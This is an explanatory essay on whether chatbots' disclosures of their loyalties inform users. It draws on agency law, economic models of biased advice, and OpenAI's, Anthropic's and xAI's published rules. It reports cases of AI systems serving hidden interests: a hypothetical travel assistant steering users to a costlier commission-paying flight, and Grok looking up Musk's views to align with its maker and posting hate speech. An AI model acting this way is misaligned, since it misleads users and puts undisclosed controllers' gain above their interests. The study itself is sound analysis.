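# Can an AI system's disclosure of its own loyalties inform its users?

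## What an AI system's loyalties are, and what it means to be informed of them

An AI chatbot takes direction from the company that trained it, the person using it, and sometimes another business that has put it on a website with its own instructions. The chatbot's loyalties are whose instructions it follows, and whose interests it puts first, when those parties want different things. Users can rarely work this out from the conversation. A short statement, here called a loyalty disclosure, could tell them who controls the system, whose interests come first, and what it will not do. Scholars of law and AI ethics have recommended versions of it for some years. Whether it works depends on how it affects the thinking of the people who receive it, which experiments can measure.

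### A travel assistant and the parties behind it

Suppose a booking company, Larkfare, runs a chatbot that helps people choose flights. A traveller asks for a good nonstop from Boston to Lisbon in May. Two flights fit and leave within the same hour. One airline charges $540 and pays Larkfare nothing, while the other charges $600 and pays Larkfare a 5% commission. If the chatbot recommends the second flight and the traveller books it, Larkfare earns $30 and the traveller pays $60 more than she had to, perhaps without learning that the cheaper flight existed. Riedl and Desai (2025) describe a nearly identical case in *AI Agents and the Law*, in which a shopping agent finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the $450 offer because its company has a deal with the seller. They call this the agentic loyalty problem.

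Larkfare is invented, but its incentive is common. Online travel agents such as Booking and Expedia have moved from ranked lists to conversation, as Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, notes, while hotels and airlines go on paying them commissions at different rates. Liu tried to measure the pull. One language model wrote sales messages with the commissions in view. A second model, standing in for the traveller, read either that message or a bare factual description of the same trip, and a fixed rule turned its impressions into a yes or a no. The sales messages produced 7.7 extra acceptances per 100 pairs with one stand-in and 3.5 with another. No human travellers took part, and Liu chose trips on which the decision was close, so these numbers are evidence that such steering can occur and a poor guide to how often it moves real customers. (Steering here means shaping a system's answers towards an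 aim the user did not set.)

Four parties can direct the assistant, each by its own means. The developer, which we can call Orrin, trains the underlying model, first on a large body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. This training sets the model's habits before any traveller uses it. Larkfare is the operator, the business that deploys the model. It directs the model mainly through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that users usually cannot see. One line in it ("recommend partner airlines first") would be enough to produce the $600 answer. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, the developer Anthropic asks its model to follow even unexplained operator instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them, such as an instruction to an airline's assistant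 not to discuss the weather.

The sponsor, here the airline that pays commission, can influence the assistant without writing to the model. It does so by paying Larkfare, which writes the system prompt and decides which airlines' fares the assistant can look up. The user can influence the assistant only through the request she types, and when that request conflicts with the system prompt, the model generally follows the prompt. The developer, the operator and the sponsor are the assistant's controllers.

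Travel companies now also place their own apps inside general chatbots. Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026) reports that these chatbots are beginning to work as referral channels. When Skift's reporters connected the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps to ChatGPT, it at first replied that it could not use them. A traveller using such apps depends on the chatbot's developer for whether a given seller appears at all, and on the seller for what appears after that.

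The parties' interests mostly overlap, but they differ over the $60. Larkfare wants the traveller back next year, so it has no reason to make a ruinous recommendation. A conflict of interest exists whenever an adviser gains from advice that is not best for the person advised, even before any bad advice is given. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a trustee who puts trust money into a venture she profits from has done wrong even if the venture succeeds, because nobody can rely on a judgment made on that basis. A traveller who hears about the commission therefore learns that Larkfare has a reason to tilt its advice, but not that this flight is a bad one.

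Lange also thinks that the developer's conflicts are harder to isolate than a commission. An adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so someone could remove the commission and leave the advice. But when a developer trains a model to keep people coming back, the measure of engagement is part of the training target. Orrin might have such an interest too, and it would be much harder to describe in a sentence that a traveller could use.

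### What a loyalty disclosure would state

A full disclosure names the controllers, gives their order of priority when they conflict, and states the limits: what the system will not do or cannot show. For the travel assistant it might read:

> This assistant runs on Orrin's AI model and works for Larkfare, a booking company. Four airlines pay Larkfare commission, and the assistant recommends their flights ahead of cheaper ones. It follows Orrin's rules first, then Larkfare's instructions, then your requests. It searches only airlines on Larkfare's list and will not predict delays.

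At 52 words, the notice leaves out the names of the four airlines and the size of the commission. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) suggests, as a rough test, that a system should disclose whatever would lead a reasonable person to consider it compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. A chatbot whose maker takes money from payday lenders should disclose that when a user asks about small-business loans. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, could remind users who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral. By this test, the commission clearly belongs in Larkfare's notice. It is less clear that Orrin's name does, since it might matter only to a traveller who asked about Orrin.

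Chatbot users already see notices that resemble a disclosure of loyalties but serve other purposes. From an identity disclosure ("You are chatting with an AI"), users learn that no human is replying, but not whom the AI works for. An accuracy warning ("AI can make mistakes") covers errors, which may fall in any direction and sometimes favour the user. If a travel assistant earns commission from an airline, however, the commission biases its recommendations toward that airline every time. A traveller who takes the accuracy warning seriously will double-check the departure time and still never suspect the choice of airline.

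A "Sponsored" label comes closer because it reveals a payment, but it applies only to a single item. In a ranked list of ten flights, the traveller can see which ones are labelled and give those less weight. Liu observes that once the assistant condenses the ten flights into a sentence of advice, there is no longer a separate listing to label. The traveller also could not learn from a label on the $600 flight that the $540 flight is missing.

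### Where the idea comes from

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues popularised the phrase "AI loyalty" in *AI loyalty* (2020). They wrote when the familiar assistants were Siri and Alexa, and already expected later ones to book people's travel. They define an AI system as loyal to the degree that it minimises conflicts of interest, makes them transparent, and puts users' interests first. Transparency is part of this definition, but their design criteria rank it second, after eliminating clear conflicts. Where a conflict remains, they say the system should indicate it "transparently and saliently", and users or auditors should be able to compare its goals with the user's own. In a follow-up, *AI Loyalty by Design* (2021), Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues ask "for whom does an AI system work?" and treat disclosing unavoidable conflicts as the least a system should do for its users.

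In a footnote to the 2020 paper, Aguirre and colleagues also object to relying on disclosure. They argue that if companies may keep their conflicts of interest so long as they declare them, they will bury the declarations in terms of use that nobody reads. If the law forbids this, the declarations will become so common that people dismiss them, as they do the notices that came with the GDPR, the European data-protection law. Aguirre and colleagues offer no experiment to support this prediction about readers. They would prefer to change how the provider earns its money, so that revenue depends on people using the assistant and not on what it recommends. If Larkfare charged travellers a flat fee and refused commissions, most of the sample disclosure would be unnecessary.

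A much older source is the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the American rules. An agent must act loyally for the benefit of the principal, the person she represents, and must not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work. An agent who bought tickets for a client and secretly kept the airline's commission would breach that duty. The client can consent to such conduct, but the consent counts only if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly, and discloses every fact that she knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the client's judgment, unless the client has shown that he already knows those facts or does not wish to know them. The consent must also concern a particular transaction or a specified type of transaction. An agent who represents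 both sides of a deal must tell each side that she also represents the other.

Agency law requires more than a banner at the top of a chat window could provide, because it treats disclosure as a step towards a decision by the client. But the text of the rule doesn't separately require that the client understood the disclosure, though the duty to deal fairly might cover this.

The rule does not bind the travel assistant itself, because agency requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and software can neither agree nor pay damages. Erickson notes that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put another person's interests first. Consumer Reports' *Engineering "Loyalty By Design" In Agentic Systems* avoids this problem by treating the software and the organisation that runs it as a single "agentic system", so that the organisation carries the obligations.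 Its example is a travel-booking agent that resists hidden kickbacks.

Larkfare is also a seller. Nobody expects a shop assistant to recommend a competing shop, and Riedl and Desai accept that a chatbot which openly represents a seller may decline to discuss a competitor's product. They object when an assistant that a platform offers to help users shop does the same. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes that a general assistant should stay on the buyer's side, and that merchants should sell through separate agents whose commercial role is plain. Larkfare's assistant falls between these roles because it sells while presenting itself like an adviser, and this is where disclosure is most useful. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that users may not know a conflict exists, and that the duty of loyalty aims to bring conflicts into the open before they do damage.

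Lange goes further than most and argues that developers already have a fiduciary relationship with people who use an assistant over a long period, because they design it to invite reliance. This includes a duty of candour, which requires developers to give users the material facts they need to protect themselves, both at the start and whenever something material changes. If a fifth airline began paying Larkfare in June, the sample disclosure would be out of date. Yet Lange puts more weight on internal safeguards than on notices, and argues that a developer should eliminate a conflict if it can, neutralise it if it cannot, and stop the conflicted activity if neither is possible. Telling users about the conflict does none of these things and leaves them to correct for it themselves.

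### Four steps to being informed

An informed user notices the AI system's disclosure of its loyalties, understands it, discounts the system's advice by the right amount, and can act on the result.

Users fail most easily at noticing the statement. Larkfare prints its 52-word statement in grey above the chat box, and a traveller thinking about Lisbon starts typing without noticing it. A researcher can test her recall by asking afterwards whether there was a statement and what it said. But a traveller who did notice it might recall "something about commission" and wrongly think it meant that Larkfare had vetted four airlines and negotiated better prices with them. To test comprehension, the researcher has to ask what follows from the text, such as which flight the assistant will recommend if an airline outside the four has the lowest fare.

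A traveller may answer that question correctly and still book the $600 flight because the assistant mentioned the flight's punctuality record and that sounded like a good reason. Or she may disbelieve everything the assistant says, including its sound warning that a 40-minute connection is too short. In both cases she has failed to discount accurately, which means reducing her trust only in the advice that is steered, and by about the right amount, which takes some calculation to work out. The notice may also be at fault. The sample notice does not name the four airlines, so even the most careful reader cannot tell whether the flight she is considering is with one of them.

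The last step depends on her circumstances as much as on what she understands. She may know exactly how far to trust the recommendation and still pay the $60, because she has ten minutes to book or because every rival site takes the same commissions.

All of this assumes that the disclosure is true. If six airlines paid Larkfare and it disclosed only four, a traveller could pass every step and still be misinformed.

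A good outcome does not prove that the disclosure worked. Some travellers compare prices out of habit and would have found the $540 flight whatever the notice contained. A randomised trial addresses this problem because researchers choose at random who sees the disclosure, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. To test discounting, researchers should also choose at random whose assistant favours the paying airlines. If every assistant favoured them, researchers could not distinguish travellers who had learned to distrust only biased advice from those who had learned to distrust all of the assistant's advice.

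Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they collect data, so that they cannot pick the most flattering result afterwards. Liu, for instance, fixed a test in advance. Readers can therefore see that the 143 pairs were too few for that test with one of the two models standing in for travellers, and that the significant result for that model came from a supplementary run of 270.

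An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, so researchers can compare studies that used different scales. If travellers who saw the disclosure averaged 7 correct answers out of 10, those who did not averaged 6, and the standard deviation was 2, the effect size would be 0.5. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

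## What theory says a user can do with a disclosed interest

To discount a recommendation accurately, the traveller has to work out how much the commission weakens it. She can do this with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but only if she knows which flights the assistant favours and how strongly. Economists have also modelled how advisers and the firms that pay them adapt to a customer who knows about the payment. In some of these models, disclosure leaves the customer worse off.

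### How far to discount a recommendation

Suppose two flights fit the request and one is sponsored, meaning its airline pays Larkfare a commission. Each is equally likely to be better for this traveller, taking price into account. An unsteered assistant names the better flight 90% of the time. A steered assistant always names the sponsored flight when it is better, and names it 60% of the time when it is worse.

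Over 100 such trips, the sponsored flight is better on 50, and the steered assistant recommends it on all of them. It also recommends the sponsored flight on 30 of the 50 trips where that flight is worse. So 50 of its 80 recommendations of the sponsored flight are right, or 62.5%. On the remaining 20 trips it recommends the other flight, and it is right every time, because it never passes over the sponsored flight when that flight is better. A traveller who understands the steering should therefore trust a recommendation of the sponsored flight much less than she would if it came from an unsteered assistant, and trust a recommendation of the other flight more.

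Now suppose she reads only that "some flights are promoted". Even if she correctly guesses how strongly the assistant steers, she does not know which of the two flights it favours. She can only apply its overall record, 70 right answers in 100, to whichever flight it recommends.

| What the traveller knows | Her trust when the assistant names the sponsored flight | Her trust when it names the other flight |
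|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she assumes no steering | 90% | 90% |
| The strength of the steering, but not its direction | 70% | 70% |
| Both | 62.5% | 100% |

Knowing the direction without the strength also helps her little. If the assistant recommended the sponsored flight in only 20% of the cases where it was worse, that recommendation would be right 83% of the time. If it always recommended the sponsored flight, it would be right 50% of the time. "This airline pays us commission" is true in both cases. A reader of Larkfare's sample notice learns neither the direction nor the strength.

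Better numbers may not change which flight she books, since at 62.5% the recommended flight is still her best guess, but they can change whether she checks elsewhere. Suppose the wrong flight costs her $60, and a thorough search on another site would identify the right one but take $10 worth of her time. If she assumes no steering, she expects to lose $6 by trusting the assistant, so she does not search, and she actually loses $18 on an average trip. With both facts, she searches only when the assistant names the sponsored flight, at an average cost of $8. With the vague notice, she searches every time and spends $10, so she gets most of the benefit. But if searching costs $20, she expects to lose less by trusting the assistant ($18) than by searching, so the vague notice leaves her no better off than the traveller who read nothing. With both facts, she would still save $2 on average.

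### Advice from an adviser with a known bias

These sums assume that the assistant's habits are fixed, but Larkfare can rewrite the system prompt once travellers start to discount what the assistant says. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an adviser who anticipates how the listener will interpret each statement. The adviser knows something that the listener does not, and the listener then makes a choice that affects them both. The listener knows exactly how the adviser's interests differ from her own, so the model in effect starts from a perfect disclosure.

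In the standard example, the unknown fact is a number *s*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener chooses a number *y* and loses (*y* − *s*)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The adviser loses (*y* − *s* − *b*)² and so would like her to choose a number that is too high by *b*, the bias. For the traveller, let *s* be the amount she should spend on a ticket, with 0 standing for $300 and 1 for $1,300. If Larkfare would like every traveller to spend $100 more than she should, *b* is 0.1.

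Exact advice cannot last under these conditions. If the traveller believed exact figures, the assistant would add $100 to each one. If she responded by subtracting $100, it would do better to add $200, and so on. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser gives vague advice, dividing the range into intervals and revealing only which one contains the truth.

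The bias limits how many intervals there can be. At the boundary between two intervals, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would gain by moving the boundary. With squared losses, each interval must therefore be 4*b* longer than the one below it. The lengths of *N* intervals add up to *N* times the shortest length, plus 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. This total must equal 1 and the shortest length must be positive, so *N* distinct messages are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

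With *b* at 0.1, the formula gives 0.4 for two messages and 1.2 for three, so the assistant can send at most two. The dividing point is 0.3, or $600. The assistant in effect tells travellers below that point to buy a cheap ticket and everyone else to buy an expensive one, and they spend $450 or $950, the middle of each interval. The boundary holds because the assistant would like a traveller who ought to spend exactly $600 to spend $700, which is $250 from both $450 and $950. Without advice, every traveller would spend $800, and the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would be $289. The two messages reduce it to $176.

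Once *b* reaches 0.25, even two messages fail the test, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 is exactly 1. An assistant that wants travellers to overspend by $250 can tell them nothing useful about how much to spend, even though they know the exact size of its bias. A smaller bias doesn't guarantee useful advice either. In the version of the theorem in Columbia University's lecture slides, equilibria exist for every number of messages up to the maximum, including one with a single message that conveys nothing.

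Knowing the adviser's bias helps the traveller in this model, because she is not fooled on average, but she still cannot recover the detail that the adviser has no reason to supply. Most travellers are better off than she is, since they can look up a fare or a punctuality record, whereas the model covers only statements that the adviser gives up nothing by making and that nobody can check. The model also assumes that the adviser calculates what to say. A language model following a fixed prompt does not calculate in this way, but a company that tested many prompts and kept the one that sold most could produce much the same result.

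### What users can infer from silence

Customers can check some facts, such as a published commission rate. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the study of advisers who may withhold information but cannot lie began with Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). Their argument, known as unravelling, implies that companies would disclose their interests even if no law required it. But a chatbot can also make false statements about its loyalties, which this approach rules out.

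Suppose five booking companies take average commissions of 0%, 2%, 4%, 6% and 8%, and travellers prefer a lower figure. If none of them published its rate, travellers would assume each took 4%, the average across the five. The companies at 0% and 2% would therefore gain by publishing. The three silent companies would then average 6%, so the one at 4% would publish too. The remaining two would average 7%, so the one at 6% would also publish. The company at 8% would gain nothing by publishing, but travellers could by then infer its rate from its silence.

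Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more when the customer buys more. The salesman may conceal facts or describe them vaguely, but may not misreport them. Milgrom proves that if the customer takes every report seriously and draws sensible conclusions from it, the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase. This happens because the customer assumes the worst that is consistent with what she has heard. By the same reasoning, a traveller who reads "commission of up to 5%" should assume 5%.

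The buyer can do this only if she can detect that the salesman is holding something back. Milgrom notes that this amounts to being able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". A traveller who has never thought about commissions does not notice that Larkfare has not mentioned them. Communication, including reading, must also take no effort. Milgrom relaxes this last assumption by supposing that the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable facts up to that limit, and the buyer infers that anything left out is no better than the worst fact reported. This variant is closer to a chat window. If Larkfare could choose which facts went into a 52-word notice, it would have reason to fill the space with favourable ones, such as its refund policy, and leave no room for the commission.

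Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument in a laboratory. A sender held private information and could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act. Senders with good news disclosed it and those with bad news withheld it, so disclosure unravelled only part of the way. Withholding benefited senders because many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence. Senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average and strongly related to how much the senders withheld.

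Receivers fell short in this way when they did not get repeated feedback. Travellers usually don't get it either, because nobody tells them after the trip what the airline paid or which cheaper flight the assistant passed over. So the experiment gives a reason to require disclosure, even though the unravelling argument alone would imply there is none. Receivers in this simple game also knew that the other player had something to disclose, which chatbot users may not know.

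But more suspicion does not always help. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest (2022)* considers an expert who sometimes has no information. A listener who knows that the expert wants her to think highly of something takes silence as a sign of bad news and lowers her opinion of that thing. If the expert was silent only because he had no information, she has made a mistake that she would have avoided if she had not known about the bias. In this model, mandatory disclosure hurts the listener when the bias is small. A traveller who knows about the commission might conclude that the assistant is hiding a sponsored flight's poor punctuality, when in fact it has no punctuality data.

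### When a hidden bias produces better advice

Li and Madarász (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, compare an adviser who must reveal a bias with one whose bias the listener has to guess. They find that in many situations both the adviser and the listener do better without disclosure. A heavily biased adviser can communicate more precisely when the listener is unsure of the bias, and less biased advisers may also do so if some advisers lean one way and some the other.

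To see how this happens in the ticket example, suppose half of all assistants are built to get travellers to overspend by $300, and the other half, which employers supply to keep travel costs down, are built to get them to underspend by $300. If every assistant reveals which kind it is, none can convey anything, because $300 is over the $250 limit. Travellers ignore them all, spend $800, and have a typical error of $289.

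If the assistants keep their leanings hidden, a recommendation of either the expensive or the cheap ticket can still be informative. An assistant that favours spending recommends the expensive ticket to anyone who ought to spend more than $500, while a cost-cutting one does so only above $1,100. The traveller cannot tell which assistant she has, so her best response is to spend $960 if she hears "expensive" and $640 if she hears "cheap". Her typical error falls to $240. Because she reacts moderately, even the assistant that favours spending recommends the cheap ticket to a traveller who ought to spend $400. It would have her spend $700, and $640 is closer to that than $960.

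This result depends on the traveller already suspecting a bias and knowing how common each kind is. Someone who believes that every assistant is neutral is mistaken, and disclosure could correct that belief. The disadvantage of disclosure that Li and Madarász found therefore applies to wary listeners, and how much it matters in practice depends on how wary people are.

### How disclosure changes commissions

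In the models so far, the bias is a given. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, let firms choose it. Two firms each offer a commission to the same adviser, who forms a private judgment about which product suits the customer. The adviser wants the commission but also loses something, *w*, if the customer ends up with the unsuitable product, perhaps through a fine, a lost reputation or a bad conscience. The adviser recommends product A if the chance that it is the suitable one is at least

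*q*\* = 1/2 − (*f*<sub>A</sub> − *f*<sub>B</sub>) / 2*w*

where *f*<sub>A</sub> and *f*<sub>B</sub> are the two commissions. With equal commissions the threshold is one half, and the advice is unbiased. If airline A pays Larkfare $30, airline B pays nothing, and an unsuitable booking costs Larkfare $100 in lost future business, the threshold falls to 35%. If an unsuitable booking costs Larkfare only $50, it falls to 20%. The commission is the same $30 in both cases, which is another reason why its size alone does not reveal the strength of the steering.

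In this model, disclosure works through the price. When a firm secretly raises its commission, the adviser recommends its product more often, and customers keep paying the same price. When the commission is public, customers realise that a recommendation now means less, so they will pay less for the product and the firm has to cut its price. This makes paying for recommendations less profitable, so both firms offer lower commissions.

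Disclosure may not improve the advice. If the two firms have equal costs, they offer equal commissions whether or not customers can see them, and the adviser recommends the more suitable product either way. If one firm has lower costs, it earns more on each sale, offers the higher commission and wins more recommendations. Some of this is useful, because it steers customers towards the product that is cheaper to supply. Disclosure reduces the low-cost firm's commission by more than its rival's, which moves some recommendations to the high-cost firm. This shift is beneficial overall if the adviser cares little about suitability, because hidden commissions would then have sent too many customers to the low-cost firm, but harmful if the adviser cares a great deal. Larkfare wants the traveller back next year, but it might still care either a little or a great deal about suitability.

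Inderst and Ottaviani assume in this model that customers draw the right conclusions from what they see. *Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) adds naive customers, who believe that the adviser always applies the unbiased threshold of one half. It cites a survey of about 6,000 recent buyers of investment products in Europe, in which more than half thought that financial advisers, or the staff of a single provider, gave completely independent advice. Naive customers overvalue recommendations, so firms can overcharge them. If disclosure makes these customers wary, it is likely to leave them better off. If they do not take in the disclosure, as may happen in a persuasive conversation with an adviser, Inderst and Ottaviani think that a cap or a ban on commissions may be needed.

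They also explain why the market may not produce the flat-fee assistant that Aguirre and colleagues would prefer. A naive customer counts a fee as a cost but does not count the bias that comes with free advice. The adviser and the seller can therefore earn more together by dropping the fee, raising the product's price and using the extra money to pay the adviser a larger commission. A rival that charged a flat fee would look worse than Larkfare to naive travellers, and competition would not correct this as long as they remained naive.

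Disclosure may also have different effects when rival payers want opposite things. *Transparency and competition for influence* (Amaral-Garcia, Calzolari and colleagues, 2026) studies payments to decision-makers such as doctors, politicians and financial advisers. In its model, mandatory disclosure allows payers to establish separate spheres of influence, where a rival's efforts no longer weaken their own, and decision-makers' choices become more polarised. If the same held for travel, a rule that exposed commissions might make competing booking assistants each favour a different airline more strongly.

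### Predictions for experiments

The Bayes calculation yields the most direct test. A notice that identifies the sponsored flights and the strength of the steering should lower trust when the assistant recommends those flights, and should leave trust in its other recommendations unchanged or raise it. A vague notice should lower trust in all its recommendations. Researchers need to record trust separately for recommendations of sponsored flights and of other flights, because average trust alone could not distinguish these results. In the worked example, a traveller with full information trusts the steered assistant 62.5% on 80 trips and 100% on 20. The average is 70%, the same as for a traveller who knows the strength of the steering but not its direction.

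Users should also discount a recommendation more when the disclosed steering is stronger. People who read that an assistant recommends a worse sponsored flight 60% of the time should trust its recommendation of that flight less than people who read that it does so 20% of the time. If both groups discount it equally, they are reacting to the presence of a warning rather than its content. Researchers can similarly test how people respond to silence by telling some participants that an assistant could have disclosed its commissions but did not. Wary participants would trust that assistant less than one that disclosed a small commission. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that many people will not be this wary, at least until they have seen how such assistants' recommendations turn out.

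Other predictions concern the adviser. If advisers adapt to disclosure, as Crawford and Sobel's adviser would, researchers have to measure the advice as well as the user's reaction to it. Experiments with human advisers can measure both, because the adviser knows whether the client has seen the disclosure. An experiment with a chatbot that gives the same answers with and without a notice measures only the user's reaction, not how the chatbot's operator would respond. Inderst and Ottaviani expect commissions and prices to change, but these changes would appear only in a real market where enough customers responded to the disclosure.

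## What AI companies and laws disclose now, and what users already believe

In late 2026, users could learn a good deal about whose instructions a chatbot follows, but mostly from documents that developers publish outside the chat. In these documents, OpenAI and Anthropic rank the parties who can direct their models, without disclosing what any particular business has told a model to do. The EU requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and a US agency has proposed treating hidden steering as deception. In surveys, most users want to know more, and some already suspect that companies bias the answers.

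### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public account of how the company wants its models to behave, gives the more detailed ranking. It assigns every instruction one of five levels of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Root rules rank first. OpenAI fixes them in the document itself, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System-level rules rank second and also come only from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. The instructions of the operator (OpenAI calls it the "developer") rank third, and the user's rank fourth. Guidelines rank last, and the model may drop them when the context suggests it should.

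If Orrin used the same ranking, the instruction "recommend partner airlines first" would outrank the traveller's request for a good flight unless one of Orrin's own rules forbade it. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the messages that outrank theirs, and that users' goals may differ from the operator's. OpenAI can also add system messages that operators do not see. If the same were true of Orrin, Larkfare could not be sure of writing a complete loyalty disclosure.

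OpenAI gives operators wide latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business to rivals. Users can switch to a rival when they notice a restriction, such as a refusal to discuss trains, but they are unlikely to switch over a hidden preference for airlines that pay commission, because they don't know about it. The naive customers in Inderst and Ottaviani's model overvalue free advice for the same reason.

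OpenAI makes firmer promises for its own product, ChatGPT. It says that people should be able to see the important rules behind the model's behaviour and the reasons for them, and that it provides this transparency mainly through the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company also promises not to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity, and to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the transparency principle but does not require it. It points out that users can always go to ChatGPT instead, but a traveller who doesn't know that Larkfare's assistant is steered has no reason to switch.

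OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), objectivity remains a default, but operators and users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. A reader can learn from this that an assistant on another company's website might have been instructed to take a side, but she can't learn whether the one she is using has been. OpenAI also concedes, as it did a year earlier, that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

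Anthropic's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, also roughly ranks whom the model should trust, with the developer first, operators second and users third. It adds some protections that operators cannot remove. The model should tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere. The model may keep a system prompt confidential but should not deny having one. Operators may limit what the model does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Larkfare and the traveller could reasonably disagree about whether a $60 overpayment breaks this last rule.

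### Published system prompts

The traveller would get a more direct answer from Larkfare's system prompt than from either document, but companies seldom publish their prompts. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts in July 2025, and only 32 came from official sources. Seventeen of these were Microsoft templates, nine came from Anthropic, four from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and two from code used at the US Veterans Administration. The other 1,277 came from public collections, which include prompts that people had extracted from chatbots whose makers keep their prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons for secrecy, such as making safety rules harder to evade.

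The study sorted the instructions into seven topics, including the AI's role, its communication style, safety and the quality of its answers. None of the seven is about who pays the operator or whose products the model should favour. Such instructions may be rare in the collection, or they may fall under broader topics. A line about partner airlines, for example, could count as part of the assistant's role. The study therefore gives no estimate of how common commercial steering is. Most of its prompts also come from general chatbots and hobbyists' custom versions of ChatGPT, whose makers have less reason than a booking company to include a line about partners.

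### What xAI's prompts revealed about Grok

xAI began publishing prompts after a scandal. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and started posting Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and where anyone can look up past edits. (Neumann and colleagues attach this explanation to a second episode in July, but xAI gave it in May.)

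In July Grok adopted racist personas and posted hate speech, and this time outsiders could follow xAI's fixes. On 9 July xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 12 July it added a milder version of the same instruction. On 15 July it told the model to rely on its independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

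On 15 July, xAI edited Grok's prompt to correct a behaviour that bears directly on the model's loyalties. xAI explained that when users asked Grok for its opinion, it had been searching for what Musk or xAI had said, to align itself with the company. xAI said the model did this because it knew who had made it. Someone checking the prompt for an order to defer to Musk would therefore have missed the behaviour until xAI added the correction, and the new line does not prove that the correction worked.

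xAI traced July's hateful posts partly to outdated code, active for 16 hours, that made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Neumann and colleagues give more general reasons why the text of a prompt does not settle how a model behaves. Models do not follow their prompts consistently, particularly over long conversations. Training limits how far a prompt can change them. The people who write "fair" or "neutral" into a prompt may mean something different from what its readers understand or what the model does, and instructions from several parties can interact in ways that none of them intended. Suppose Larkfare published a prompt that said only "recommend the best-value flight". The assistant could still favour partner airlines if its search tool listed their flights first.

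The people who read the prompts were mostly journalists, programmers and researchers. In July 2025, the most popular GitHub collection of chatbot prompts had about 65,900 stars, which work like bookmarks. That is a lot for technical text but very few next to the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Publishing a prompt can still help people who never read it, because a journalist who finds a suspicious line can tell them.

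### Advertisements in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can learn about one kind of payment, advertising, within the conversation. When OpenAI announced advertising in January 2026, it said that ads would be labelled, would appear below the answer and separate from it, and would not influence the answer. If OpenAI keeps to this, the label discloses everything the advertiser has paid for. Larkfare's commission changes the answer itself, so a label on a box below the answer would not disclose the commission.

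Xu and colleagues designed a system to keep answers and advertising separate. The model first writes its answer without any advertising, and the platform then inserts advertisements. Companies submit these in advance, so the platform can screen the wording and mark each one. In some rival designs, advertisers bid to influence the text while the model is writing it. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found it hard to recognise advertisements that a model had blended into its reply. But even in their design, users can see only that an item is an advertisement, and they have to trust the platform that the answer above it is independent.

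| Disclosure | What a user can learn about controllers, priorities and limits | Approximate length | Where she would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025 version) | OpenAI outranks the operator, who outranks her; what the model must never do | 40,000 words | OpenAI's website |
| Anthropic's constitution | A similar but looser order; protections that operators cannot remove | Over 20,000 words | Anthropic's website |
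| Published system prompts | What Anthropic or xAI tells its own chatbot, but not what other businesses tell theirs | 2,000 words on average for Anthropic, 500 for xAI | Anthropic's release notes; GitHub |
| Advertisement label in ChatGPT | That someone paid for one item | A word or two | Below the answer |

She would need nearly three hours to read the Model Spec at 240 words a minute, and she would still not know about the four airlines.

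### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems for direct use by the public must design them so that people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. This does not apply if it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. This is an identity disclosure, and Larkfare could comply with the words "You are chatting with an AI". Article 50 does not require it to name Orrin or mention commissions, although advertising rules may.

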